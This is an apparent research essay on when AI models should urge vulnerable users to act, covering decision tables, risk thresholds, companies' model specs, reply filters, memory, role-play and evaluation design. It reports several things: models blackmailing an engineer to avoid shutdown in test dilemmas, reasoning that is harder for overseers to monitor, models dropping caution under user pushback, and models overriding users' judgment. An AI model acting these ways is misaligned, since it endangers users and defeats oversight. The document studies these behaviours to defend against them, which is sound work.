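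Urgency determines whether the assistant has time to ask questions first. Crisis counsellors mostly ask and suggest, but they give instructions when a suicide attempt is under way. A resignation can nearly always wait until morning, so "sleep on it" may be the most useful directive for someone about to quit a job.

### What the answers add up to

The table combines the four answers into rules. "Forbidden" means the assistant never urges the act, even if the user asks it to. "Discouraged" means the assistant needs a good reason from the conversation to urge the act, and "required" means leaving the directive out is a fault.

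| What the reply urges | No sign of danger | Some signs | Clear danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grave or irreversible act away from safety, such as stopping lithium abruptly | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cutting off someone who could help, such as hiding a plan from a doctor | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A major life decision, such as leaving a husband | Discouraged | Forbidden | Forbidden |
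| A small, reversible act, such as going to bed earlier | Allowed | Allowed | Discouraged |
| A step towards safety that isn't an emergency, such as ringing a prescriber | Allowed | Required | Required, after any urgent step |
| An emergency step towards safety, such as calling an ambulance | Discouraged | Allowed | Required |

Major life decisions have their own row because whether they do harm depends on what the user values, which the assistant rarely knows. Someone in crisis may also want something different in a week. But leaving a house to escape immediate violence belongs in the bottom row, since it is an emergency step towards safety. Sleep advice is normally harmless, but it is a distraction for someone who has said she intends to die tonight.

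These rules cover urging people to act, so the assistant can still explain to anyone what lithium does and how prescribers reduce the dose. The assistant also should not endorse an act it is forbidden to urge. Reviewers still have to check the content of one-sided descriptions separately.

The middle column will cause the most disagreement because "some signs" covers everything from a bad night's sleep to a hint about suicide. Rule-writers can make the phrase more precise by deciding how likely danger has to be before a protective directive is worth giving.

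### How likely danger has to be

Let p be the chance that the user is in danger. If she is, telling her to ring her prescriber gains her B on average. If she isn't, the directive costs her C, which might include a wasted phone call, some irritation and less willingness to confide next time. The assistant should give the directive when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

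Suppose that a needless directive does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 50 units of good. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The directive is then worth giving when the user's chance of being in danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. An assistant that gave it to users just above that threshold would be wrong about 49 times out of 50 and still do more good than harm. If it gave the directive to 1,000 users who each had a 5% chance of being in danger, it would do about 2,500 units of good for the 50 or so who needed it and about 950 units of harm to the others.

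B is smaller than the full value of preventing the harm, because some users will ignore the directive and others would have got help anyway. If a user in a manic episode is half as likely to comply, B falls by half and the threshold rises. Directives also have different downsides, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Protective directive | C | B | Worth giving above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ring your prescriber today" | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
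| The same, to someone half as likely to comply | 1 | 25 | 3.8% |
| "Call an ambulance now" | 20 | 200 | 9.1% |
| A helpline number shown beside the reply | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |

Calling an ambulance requires the strongest evidence, even though it can do the most good, because a needless ambulance is so costly. Giving a helpline number requires the least because the user can easily ignore it. Anthropic takes a similar approach on its Claude website. *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to human support. Developers can give a protective directive on weaker evidence if they make it less intrusive.

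The threshold also determines how much evidence the assistant needs. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in one in 300 Claude conversations. If that is roughly the chance that an unknown user is in danger, the odds of danger are 1 to 299. These are below the threshold of C to B, or 1 to 50, so they don't justify telling everyone to ring a prescriber. The assistant needs a sign that is about six times as common among people in danger as among everyone else (299/50). Nine days without lithium and hardly any sleep is surely such a sign, but "I'm tired" probably isn't.

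The one-in-300 figure is a rough guide at best, because it includes people who only wanted help with code. It also covers several kinds of vulnerability, and calling a prescriber would help with only some of them.

The formula covers only one directive at a time, but a tenth reminder to seek help does more harm than the first. The user may stop mentioning how she feels, and the assistant will then have less information when she is in danger. The formula also adds up gains and losses for different people. In the example of 1,000 users, 950 are burdened so that 50 can benefit. That seems fair when the burden is a phone call, but much less fair when it is a police visit.

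### When the same sum forbids a directive

The calculation reverses when the directive leads away from safety. Suppose an assistant could tell a user to stop a medicine tonight. Let G be what she gains from this, compared with hearing her options described, if stopping is right for her. Let L be what she loses if it is dangerous, and let p now be the chance that it is. Telling her to stop is worthwhile only when

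(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 50, a directive that could cause harm is justified only if the chance of danger is below about 2%, the same figure above which a protective directive is justified. If the harm is irreversible, L is far larger. With an illustrative L of 5,000, the chance has to be below 0.02%. If the danger of stopping were as common as severe vulnerability was in the Claude conversations, the chance would be about 17 times that limit before the user had said anything worrying.

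G is small because a user who would benefit from stopping loses little by ringing a pharmacist first. This is why the table lists such directives as forbidden even when there is no sign of danger. A short conversation can't establish with that much certainty that a stranger is safe. The case is different for a user who is coming off lithium on her psychiatrist's schedule, because telling her to follow it keeps her in the psychiatrist's care.

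### What developers have written

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first draft, described in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), models were to "inform, not influence". If a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade anyone.

The draft also told models to give people information on medical, legal and financial matters "without providing regulated advice". In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The bad reply states a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The good reply explains possible causes but still gives a protective directive, that someone with sudden, frequent or severe dizziness should consult a doctor.

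The draft's rule on regulated advice was a default rather than a fixed rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise separates root-level rules, which users and developers can't change, from defaults, some of which they can. The October 2025 edition told models not to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and to acknowledge a person's feelings without confirming a false belief. It also discouraged language that could isolate users from other people.

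In August 2025, OpenAI said that when someone asks ChatGPT whether to break up with their boyfriend, it should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. The company applied this to "high-stakes personal decisions" in general.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, and the two most relevant here are human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

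The new text tries to reconcile the two. It warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", but it also tells the model to consider what users might think on reflection. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads this as an instruction to warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. It is much easier to decide how to respond to an angry email than to a manic user who has stopped treatment.

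Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the rule on self-harm and delusions has presumably survived in some form. An intermediate update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This is very different from telling someone who believes the Earth is flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

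OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. They put safety ahead of other aims, such as intellectual freedom, when these conflict. This amounts to moving teenagers one column to the right in the decision table.

Anthropic relies more on judgment than on separate rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while giving weight to their long-term wellbeing. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy. The document also counts needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures.

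The constitution has firmer rules for emergencies. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has restricted it to other subjects. Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if nothing in the conversation indicates a risk. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic supplements the constitution with instructions on subjects including medical advice.

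Google's public rules for Gemini are shorter and mostly list what the assistant should not produce. Its 2024 policy guidelines for the Gemini app ruled out instructions for suicide and self-harm, as well as medical claims that contradict the scientific consensus and could do serious harm. It is easier to check whether an assistant follows a list of forbidden outputs than whether it follows a general appeal to care, but such a list doesn't specify when the assistant has to say something.

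None of these documents guarantees what a model will do. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Both models are now old, and their results on conversations about suicide could be worse than these overall scores. Anthropic warns in *Claude new constitution* that Claude's replies might not always live up to the document.

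### The same three messages under each set of rules

Three invented messages show where the companies' rules differ:

- Lithium: "I stopped my lithium nine days ago. I've hardly slept and I feel incredible."
- Marriage: "We've been arguing for months. Should I leave my husband?"
- Letters: "I've written the letters. After tonight nobody will have to worry about me."

The companies haven't published answers to these messages, so the answers in the table are inferences from their general rules. The inferences for OpenAI assume that the 2025 rules on mania and personal decisions still apply.

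| Message | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Don't encourage the mania; explain the risk and suggest a professional | Weigh wellbeing against autonomy; give safety information if life is at risk | Make no harmful false claims about lithium | "Ring your prescriber today" is required; "stay off it" is forbidden |
| Marriage | Help her think it through without giving a verdict | Treat the decision as hers; a frank opinion is possible | No specific rule | Urging her to leave or stay is discouraged |
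| Letters | Don't encourage self-harm; guide her to real-world support | Point to emergency help | Give no instructions for suicide | An immediate step towards safety is required |

The companies agree most about the letters. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to direct this user towards help, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes changing ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and to direct users towards help more reliably. Google's guidelines clearly exclude the worst reply but don't specify the best one.

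The message about lithium is harder because it doesn't mention any harm. An assistant that only applied a rule against regulated advice could explain the risk of mania and stop there. One that only favoured autonomy might do the same, on the grounds that taking the drug is her choice. Either reply would be accurate, but it would leave someone whose judgment is probably impaired to work out that she needs to ring someone today.

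The case is even harder if she adds, "And don't tell me to see a doctor." OpenAI's scheme lets users explicitly override user-level principles, so the result depends on the level of each applicable rule. Anthropic's condition about signs of risk works better here. A user can reasonably ask an assistant to stop mentioning therapists every time she complains about work. But a request that comes with signs of mania may itself be a symptom, and the assistant should still tell her to ring her prescriber.

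### Autonomy against protection

Many critics of cautious assistants complain that an adult who asks a direct question gets a list of considerations and advice to consult a professional. She may have no professional to consult, or may have to wait months for an appointment. Rules that discourage assistants from giving directions can be paternalistic, because they assume she can't cope with a straight answer. They can also leave someone in danger with a list of options when she needs to be told what to do.

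OpenAI raises a related worry about models that act on their own idea of what is good for people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI prefers models that follow instructions within fixed limits, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. On this view, an assistant that withholds or slants an answer for the user's own good takes a decision away from her.

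The opposite worry is that a straight answer will replace the user's judgment with the model's. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values risks disempowering them, "however well-intentioned" it is. They found conversations in which Claude called a third person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

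These researchers object to deference when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit her own values. They note that children properly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. A patient who follows her doctor's advice because she wants to stay well is still acting on her own values.

The demand for straight answers fails in the marriage example. The assistant has heard only the wife's side, perhaps an hour after a fight, and a single word from her could change the answer. If she asks for "just yes or no" and it says "leave", it expresses certainty it doesn't have. An assistant also answers the same question for many people, so if it tends to say "leave", it will push all of them towards leaving.

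But holding back would be a serious mistake if the wife wrote, "He choked me last night. Should I leave?" An assistant that followed OpenAI's 2025 statement literally might ask what she values in the marriage and help her list the pros and cons, even though she could be killed. Telling her to leave tonight could also be dangerous, because an abuser may retaliate when a victim tries to get away, and the assistant doesn't know whether she has anywhere to go. It should tell her plainly that choking is a sign of serious danger, and tell her to contact a domestic violence service from a phone he can't check, or the emergency services if he is a threat now.

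That reply is firm about her next step and leaves the decision about her marriage to her. Likewise, an assistant can tell a user to ring her prescriber today without deciding whether she should take lithium for the rest of her life. Rule-writers can resolve much of the dispute by treating the immediate step and the larger decision separately. The immediate step usually takes little effort and can be reversed, and it gives the user more time and help with the larger decision.

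A crude rule that assistants should urge people to take steps towards safety doesn't resolve every case. A man with advanced cancer tells an assistant that he has talked to his doctors and family and is stopping chemotherapy. Stopping will probably shorten his life, so under the rule the assistant would urge him to ring his oncologist, even though he has already talked to his doctors. His decision is grave and irreversible, but nothing suggests that his judgment is impaired, and repeated urging would treat a considered choice as a sign that it is. The assistant should not urge him to stop chemotherapy either, but it can accept his decision and help him with whatever he came to ask.

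Other people need an instruction before they have time to reflect. Someone who writes, "I took far too many painkillers this afternoon, but I feel fine now," may believe the danger has passed. With some painkillers, serious damage appears only after a day or more. Deferring to their judgment would mean relying on a belief that is probably false, so the assistant has to tell them to call emergency services now.

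A user who expects to become ill again could settle part of the dispute in advance. While she is well, the woman with bipolar disorder could tell her assistant, "If I ever say I've stopped my lithium and feel incredible, tell me to ring my sister, and don't let me talk you out of it." Psychiatric patients already make similar arrangements, called advance directives, with their doctors. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could follow such an instruction, and would then be acting on her judgment rather than its own. She will probably try to cancel the instruction during an episode, so she should also decide beforehand whether the assistant should let her.

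## Making an assistant keep to the rules

Even if a developer requires its assistant to tell someone who has stopped lithium to ring her prescriber, the assistant may still congratulate her on stopping. To prevent this, the developer can train the model differently, change the instructions it receives with each conversation, check each reply before the user sees it, or redesign the product around the model. A later safeguard can catch a mistake that an earlier one let through, as long as the two don't miss the same kinds of mistake.

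### What a preference model rewards

A preference model learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies and gives each reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater chooses reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If raters choose "Stay off it, you finally feel like yourself" over "Ring your prescriber today" two times in three, training moves the first reply's score to about 0.7 above the second's. The raters' choices don't show whether the user was in hospital a week later.

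Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would steer an assistant away from replies that take over the user's judgment. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such replies, for example by ending with a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model marked which ones took over the user's judgment. The researchers drew N of the replies to each conversation and kept the one the preference model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. The larger N is, the more the preference model influences the result.

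Suppose that 60% of the replies take over the user's judgment and N is 8. A preference model that always scored such replies below the others would select one only if all eight were of that kind, which happens 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). One that always scored them above the others would select one 99.9% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to whether a reply took over the user's judgment, the share would stay at 60% for any N. The real preference model came closest to this last case, since the share changed little as N grew, so it offered no dependable protection on these prompts.

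The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, sometimes giving different marks to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant to pass this grader might get one that gives the same orders and adds the phrase.

Users' own ratings seem to be a worse guide than the preference model. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users who had apparently taken on a false belief still rated the conversation above average, but those who had apparently acted against their own values rated it well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done.

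A developer who studies the thumbs-down ratings will therefore find the conversation about a break-up message that a user regrets sending, but probably not the one with a man who now believes his neighbours are sending him signals. Asking for ratings a month later might reveal more regret, but it would be less likely to identify conversations like the man's, because most users who adopted a false belief showed no sign of doubting it. For those conversations, the developer needs ratings from someone else, such as a clinician. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

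### Whether training carries over

Developers also train assistants on examples of good replies. Nobody can write an example for every crisis, so the training has to carry over to situations the examples don't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this problem with a different kind of misbehaviour. They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI working for a company could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. The rate fell to about 3% when the training replies also explained the assistant's reasons.

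In another set of training examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples matched the effect of training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training the model simply to behave well in test-like scenarios had not improved its results on separate audits.

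The quality of the example replies mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. For the test-like scenarios, selecting training replies with a preference model worked worse than selecting them with an LLM judge. The researchers suspect the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

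These results suggest that developers should teach rules about directives with examples that give reasons. An example reply could tell the lithium user to ring her prescriber today because a high mood with little sleep can be the start of mania. The results also suggest that a developer shouldn't train on close copies of its own test messages. The assistant could then score perfectly on suicide prompts and still tell people to throw away their tablets. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. None of their experiments involved users in crisis, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation.

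Examples can also be ambiguous. An assistant trained on replies that send people to a doctor might learn to protect people or to get rid of difficult conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this by first training a model on documents that discuss the rules it is meant to follow. They found that two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which rules the earlier documents described. A developer could use such documents to explain why the assistant refers people to a doctor, and to say that a referral is no reason to stop helping.

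Experience inside Anthropic has been less encouraging than these experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to form Claude's character often affect it only in a limited range of situations. Both accounts could be right, since a method can work well in one set of tests and still fail in some of the many other situations where people use the product. It would be unwise to rely on training alone to stop an assistant from ever telling someone to stay off lithium.

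### Instructions to the model

A developer can change a system prompt in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Luettgau and colleagues tested two safety prompts in the UK trial of everyday advice. The longer one led to slightly fewer suggestions but did not measurably lower the rate of harmful advice.

The researchers conclude that prompting has a limited effect on safety, but their data can't rule out a useful effect. Only 22 conversations contained any potentially harmful advice, too few for a precise comparison. Even the shorter prompt told the model to keep the user safe, and the only group without such an instruction talked about hobbies. A longer general prompt may therefore add little to a short one, but the trial doesn't provide much evidence about having no safety prompt.

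A specific instruction might do more, such as "If a user has stopped a psychiatric medicine and is barely sleeping, tell them to ring their prescriber today." The trial didn't test such instructions. A list of them would also grow after every incident without covering the next one.

The developer's instructions also compete with whatever the user has written. Sharma and colleagues describe people in romantic relationships with Claude who gave it long system prompts, "memory files" and rules for the relationship. After a hundred exchanges, the developer's paragraph about safety may be a tiny part of the text the model is continuing. System prompts are perhaps most useful for facts that training can't supply, such as the local emergency number, the user's age group and whether a human counsellor is available.

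### A filter on each reply

Luettgau and colleagues also built a filter to protect the participants in their trial. They did so in four steps:

1. Clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors helped write grading guides and graded about 6,700 sample replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two of them graded each reply, and a third stepped in if their grades were more than a point apart.
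2. The researchers set aside the grades of the least consistent graders and dropped replies on which the experts still disagreed. This left 6,274 examples.
3. They used these to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights are public, to separate safe replies (grades 0 and 1) from harmful ones (grades 3 and 4).
4. During the trial, this model checked every reply from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote another.

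Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 77% to 96% on examples left out of its training. GPT-4o, which is much larger but was only prompted, scored 93%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97% after the same fine-tuning. Because the small model is cheap to run and about as accurate as the larger ones, a developer can afford to use it to check every reply.

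The 96% applies mainly to clear cases. The professionals agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the subject, and the researchers had removed the replies that caused the most disagreement. Replies graded 2 were classed as neither safe nor harmful. The model predicted the exact grade with 70% accuracy. A reply such as "Nobody who feels fine needs to keep taking pills" could fall between safe and harmful.

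After the trial, the researchers read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, this advice would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Neither figure includes harmful replies that the filter missed, so both could be too low. A model that rarely gives the general public bad advice in one short conversation may do worse with someone in psychosis.

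The same filter protects people less well in a conversation that has already gone wrong. Let h be the share of the assistant's drafts that are harmful, m the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and f the share of safe drafts that it flags by mistake. If the assistant keeps redrafting until a reply passes, then

share of delivered replies that are harmful = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

The table assumes that m and f are both 4%.

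| Drafts that are harmful | Delivered replies that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 27% |

The top row is close to the rate in the trial. The bottom row might describe a persona that has spent weeks encouraging a man to join it in death. Nearly all its drafts are harmful, so redrafting mostly gives another harmful draft a chance to get through. The true figure could be higher, because a filter that misses one euphemism will probably miss the next version of it. After two or three flags in a row, the product should stop redrafting and send a reply clinicians wrote in advance.

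The number of false alarms a developer can accept also depends on what happens after a flag. If 0.09% of replies are harmful and the filter wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones, it raises about 46 false alarms for each harmful reply it catches. That is tolerable if a false alarm only makes the user wait a few seconds for another reply, but not if every flag alerts the user's parents.

A filter also needs enough of the conversation to assess the reply. "Go on, you've earned it" is harmless if the user is considering a slice of cake, but dangerous if they have just mentioned the tablets in the kitchen. Many filters read only the last few exchanges to save time and money, so by the evening they can miss a user's earlier remark about stopping lithium. One remedy is to keep a short running record of danger signs and give it to the filter with each new reply. Once the record shows that a user has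 stopped lithium, the filter can flag replies on weaker evidence.

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity instead. The difficulty of monitoring reasoning matters less for directives than for hidden sabotage, since a directive can only influence users through words they can read or hear.

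### Long conversations, memory and role-play

Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. In one group of conversations about medical and conspiracy theories, Claude gave up its initial caution after users pushed back. The risk that users would hand over their value judgments or actions stayed level more often. Limiting the length of conversations might therefore help most with delusions, although users who are becoming more deluded may also be more likely to keep talking.

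A hard limit on use could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Some of the users who depended most on Claude were distressed about message limits and about losing conversations. Roughly a quarter of the heavily dependent users had no working support from other people, so a product that cuts them off at midnight may leave them with nobody. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant could pause now and then to check how the user is doing, though they didn't test this. A developer could also have a fresh copy of the model read the transcript and decide whether the assistant should change its approach.

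Memory can make an assistant safer or more dangerous. An assistant that remembers a diagnosis can recognise what nine nights of little sleep might mean, and Sharma and colleagues think one that knows a user's values might be less likely to distort them. But memory can also carry a delusion or a possessive persona into every new conversation. Personal information made people in the UK trial slightly more likely to follow advice, so Luettgau and colleagues say memory features need careful oversight.

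It would make sense for developers to store safety facts, such as "takes lithium" or "ring her sister", separately from a persona's history, so that they can delete the persona and keep the facts. Some users will rebuild the persona anyway. Sharma and colleagues describe people who had made their own systems for preserving an AI partner's identity between conversations.

The blackmail research gives some indirect support for limits on role-play. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in one of their tests when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think that a model detached from its trained character falls back on what it learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. If the same happens with companions, a user who renames the assistant and has it play his wife may lose some of the protection that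 training provided. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test was about sabotage and used an older model.

The simplest rule is that the assistant stops role-playing whenever an act in the story could affect the user's real life. It should then stay out of character until the danger has passed, because resuming the persona two messages later may undo the warning. But rules about personas wouldn't apply to most attached users. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, the great majority of attachment was to the assistant itself, not to a character the user had built. In one group, more than half of those in a romantic relationship with the assistant said the relationship was real.

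### Age checks and warnings

A company can ask users for their date of birth, but children can lie about it. Many adults will object to showing an identity document, and estimates of age based on how someone writes will sometimes be wrong. A school-issued laptop like Emma's is a strong clue that the user is a minor, and it is easy to check.

An age check is useful only if it changes how the assistant behaves. Under the decision table, the assistant treats a teenager as strictly as an adult who shows more signs of danger. Someone who has written goodbye letters needs an immediate step towards safety at any age, so getting the age wrong matters most when the danger is less obvious. Minors may also need different filters. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites YouthSafe, a project that showed general safeguards can miss risks specific to young people and built a specialised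 one.

One study tested warnings to users. The researchers made a browser extension that sends each exchange to a language model, by default one from a different company than the chatbot's. If this model finds a problem, such as flattery, overconfidence or reliance on medical advice, a small label appears under the reply, and users can click it to read an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks.

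Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily change what they did. One reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much flattery they received in reply. The labels were designed not to interrupt, so a more forceful warning might have had more effect, but people also learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. Someone in a manic episode is unlikely to click on a label to learn why the praise she is enjoying may be excessive.

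Warnings also had little effect in the experiments on e-books and investments. They may be worth having for people who are well enough to use them, but a developer shouldn't count them as protection for people in crisis.

### Involving another person

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, had a therapist, a best friend and parents who knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she told the chatbot, but none of these people, about her suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide. People who could have helped her were already in her life, but they didn't know what she had told the chatbot.

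In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets ChatGPT alert a person the user has chosen if it detects a serious safety risk. It works only for users who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that the feature was hard to find that September. ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of a different app.

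OpenAI told NPR that adoption of the feature was good but gave no figures. It said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone's typed messages show suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is a bad moment to ask a person to fill in a form, and Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

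Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who is very upset to follow. In her focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden to others, and she wasn't sure a chatbot could help them overcome that belief.

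Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how often the alerts go out or whether they help. They could do harm, for example if a woman names her husband as her contact and he later becomes violent. The product should remind users now and then whom they have chosen and make it easy to choose someone else. Some people may stop confiding in an assistant that might tell someone. The product should explain beforehand what triggers an alert and what the contact will see, because a user who finds out afterwards may never disclose anything again.

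Handing the conversation to a trained counsellor avoids the need for a friend or relative. The argument for it is that counsellors can do things assistants can't, such as consult a supervisor and send an ambulance. But people could drop out during the handover. If the assistant only gives a phone number, the user has to start again with a stranger. With the user's consent, a product could instead open a chat with a crisis line in the same window and pass on a short summary. The assistant should stay in the conversation until the counsellor answers.

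The main constraint on handing conversations to people is staff. If a product has a million conversations a day and hands over one in a thousand, staff have to answer 1,000 people every day, many of them at night. A company that sends them all to a public crisis line without paying for more counsellors moves its costs onto that line and makes other callers wait longer.

### Failures that look like success

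The number of times an assistant refers a user to help, which Google and OpenAI both cited in response to lawsuits, can hide the worst conversations. It is more useful to check the several replies after a referral, especially for whether the assistant resumes a persona or keeps repeating the same paragraph about a hotline between harmful replies. After a referral, the product should let the assistant direct the user only towards safety until the danger has passed.

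An indirect directive, such as the alleged reply to Madison about surrender, can pass a filter because its wording is innocent. The user's next message is often more revealing than the reply. If the filter flagged nothing but he then writes "OK, I'll do it tonight" or "she told me to", a reviewer should read back to find what he took as an instruction. An increase in one-sided descriptions after a developer trains or filters out direct orders is another sign of indirect directives.

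A refusal can also fail someone in danger. If a user asks which of his tablets are most dangerous, the assistant should not tell him, but replying only "I can't help with that" gives him no support. In the logs, this exchange looks like a rule working as intended. The warning signs are a crisis message followed by a short refusal and then silence, or the same question asked a few minutes later in a new conversation as part of a story. A user who stops replying may have rung a friend or taken the tablets, and the company usually can't tell which.

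The assistant can refuse the request without ending the conversation. It could write, "I won't help with that, but I'm staying here. Have you taken anything tonight?" It should then give the protective directive that fits his answer. The prewritten reply sent in place of a series of flagged drafts should ask the same question, because the users who receive it are likely to include those in the most danger.

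## Testing an assistant and monitoring it after release

A developer can train an assistant on good rules, filter its replies and still release a product that tells a manic user to stay off lithium. Tests can catch many such failures before anyone gets hurt. Others are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size, or occur in situations nobody thought to test, so the developer also has to monitor real conversations and decide when to report them to someone.

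### Choosing the scenarios

The decision table for directives combines six kinds of act with three levels of danger, and a test needs scenarios for each of the 18 combinations. A team that writes only suicide scenarios won't learn whether its assistant tells people to hide a plan from their doctor. Combinations where a mistake would do the most harm should have the most scenarios. The test should also include users who show no sign of danger, because otherwise an assistant that told everyone to call an ambulance would get a perfect score.

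Pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail are especially informative. A tester could ask "What does lithium actually do?" in one conversation, then ask it in another after saying that she stopped taking it nine days ago and has hardly slept. Both conversations call for a description of the drug, but in the second the assistant should also say "Ring your prescriber today." If both replies are the same, the assistant has missed the warning sign or ignored it.

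Testers also need to vary the wording without changing the risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) did this by having 43 American therapists and trainees play five fictional clients. The researchers wrote statements expressing seven known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, and ordered them differently for each client. The participants put each statement into their own words, and each message disclosed one more risk factor.

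Even good actors may write tidier messages than people in crisis do. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, drawn from the same collection as the earlier study of delusional spirals. It lists eleven previous evaluations, and only one of them used real conversations. The team cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm. Eight researchers read the candidates and kept 677 conversation histories, of which 589 were unique because some were used for more than one behaviour.

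To protect the participants, the researchers replaced names in the real logs with invented ones, which sometimes included a professional title that looked odd in a casual chat. A model might detect from such oddities that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Conversations with many turns

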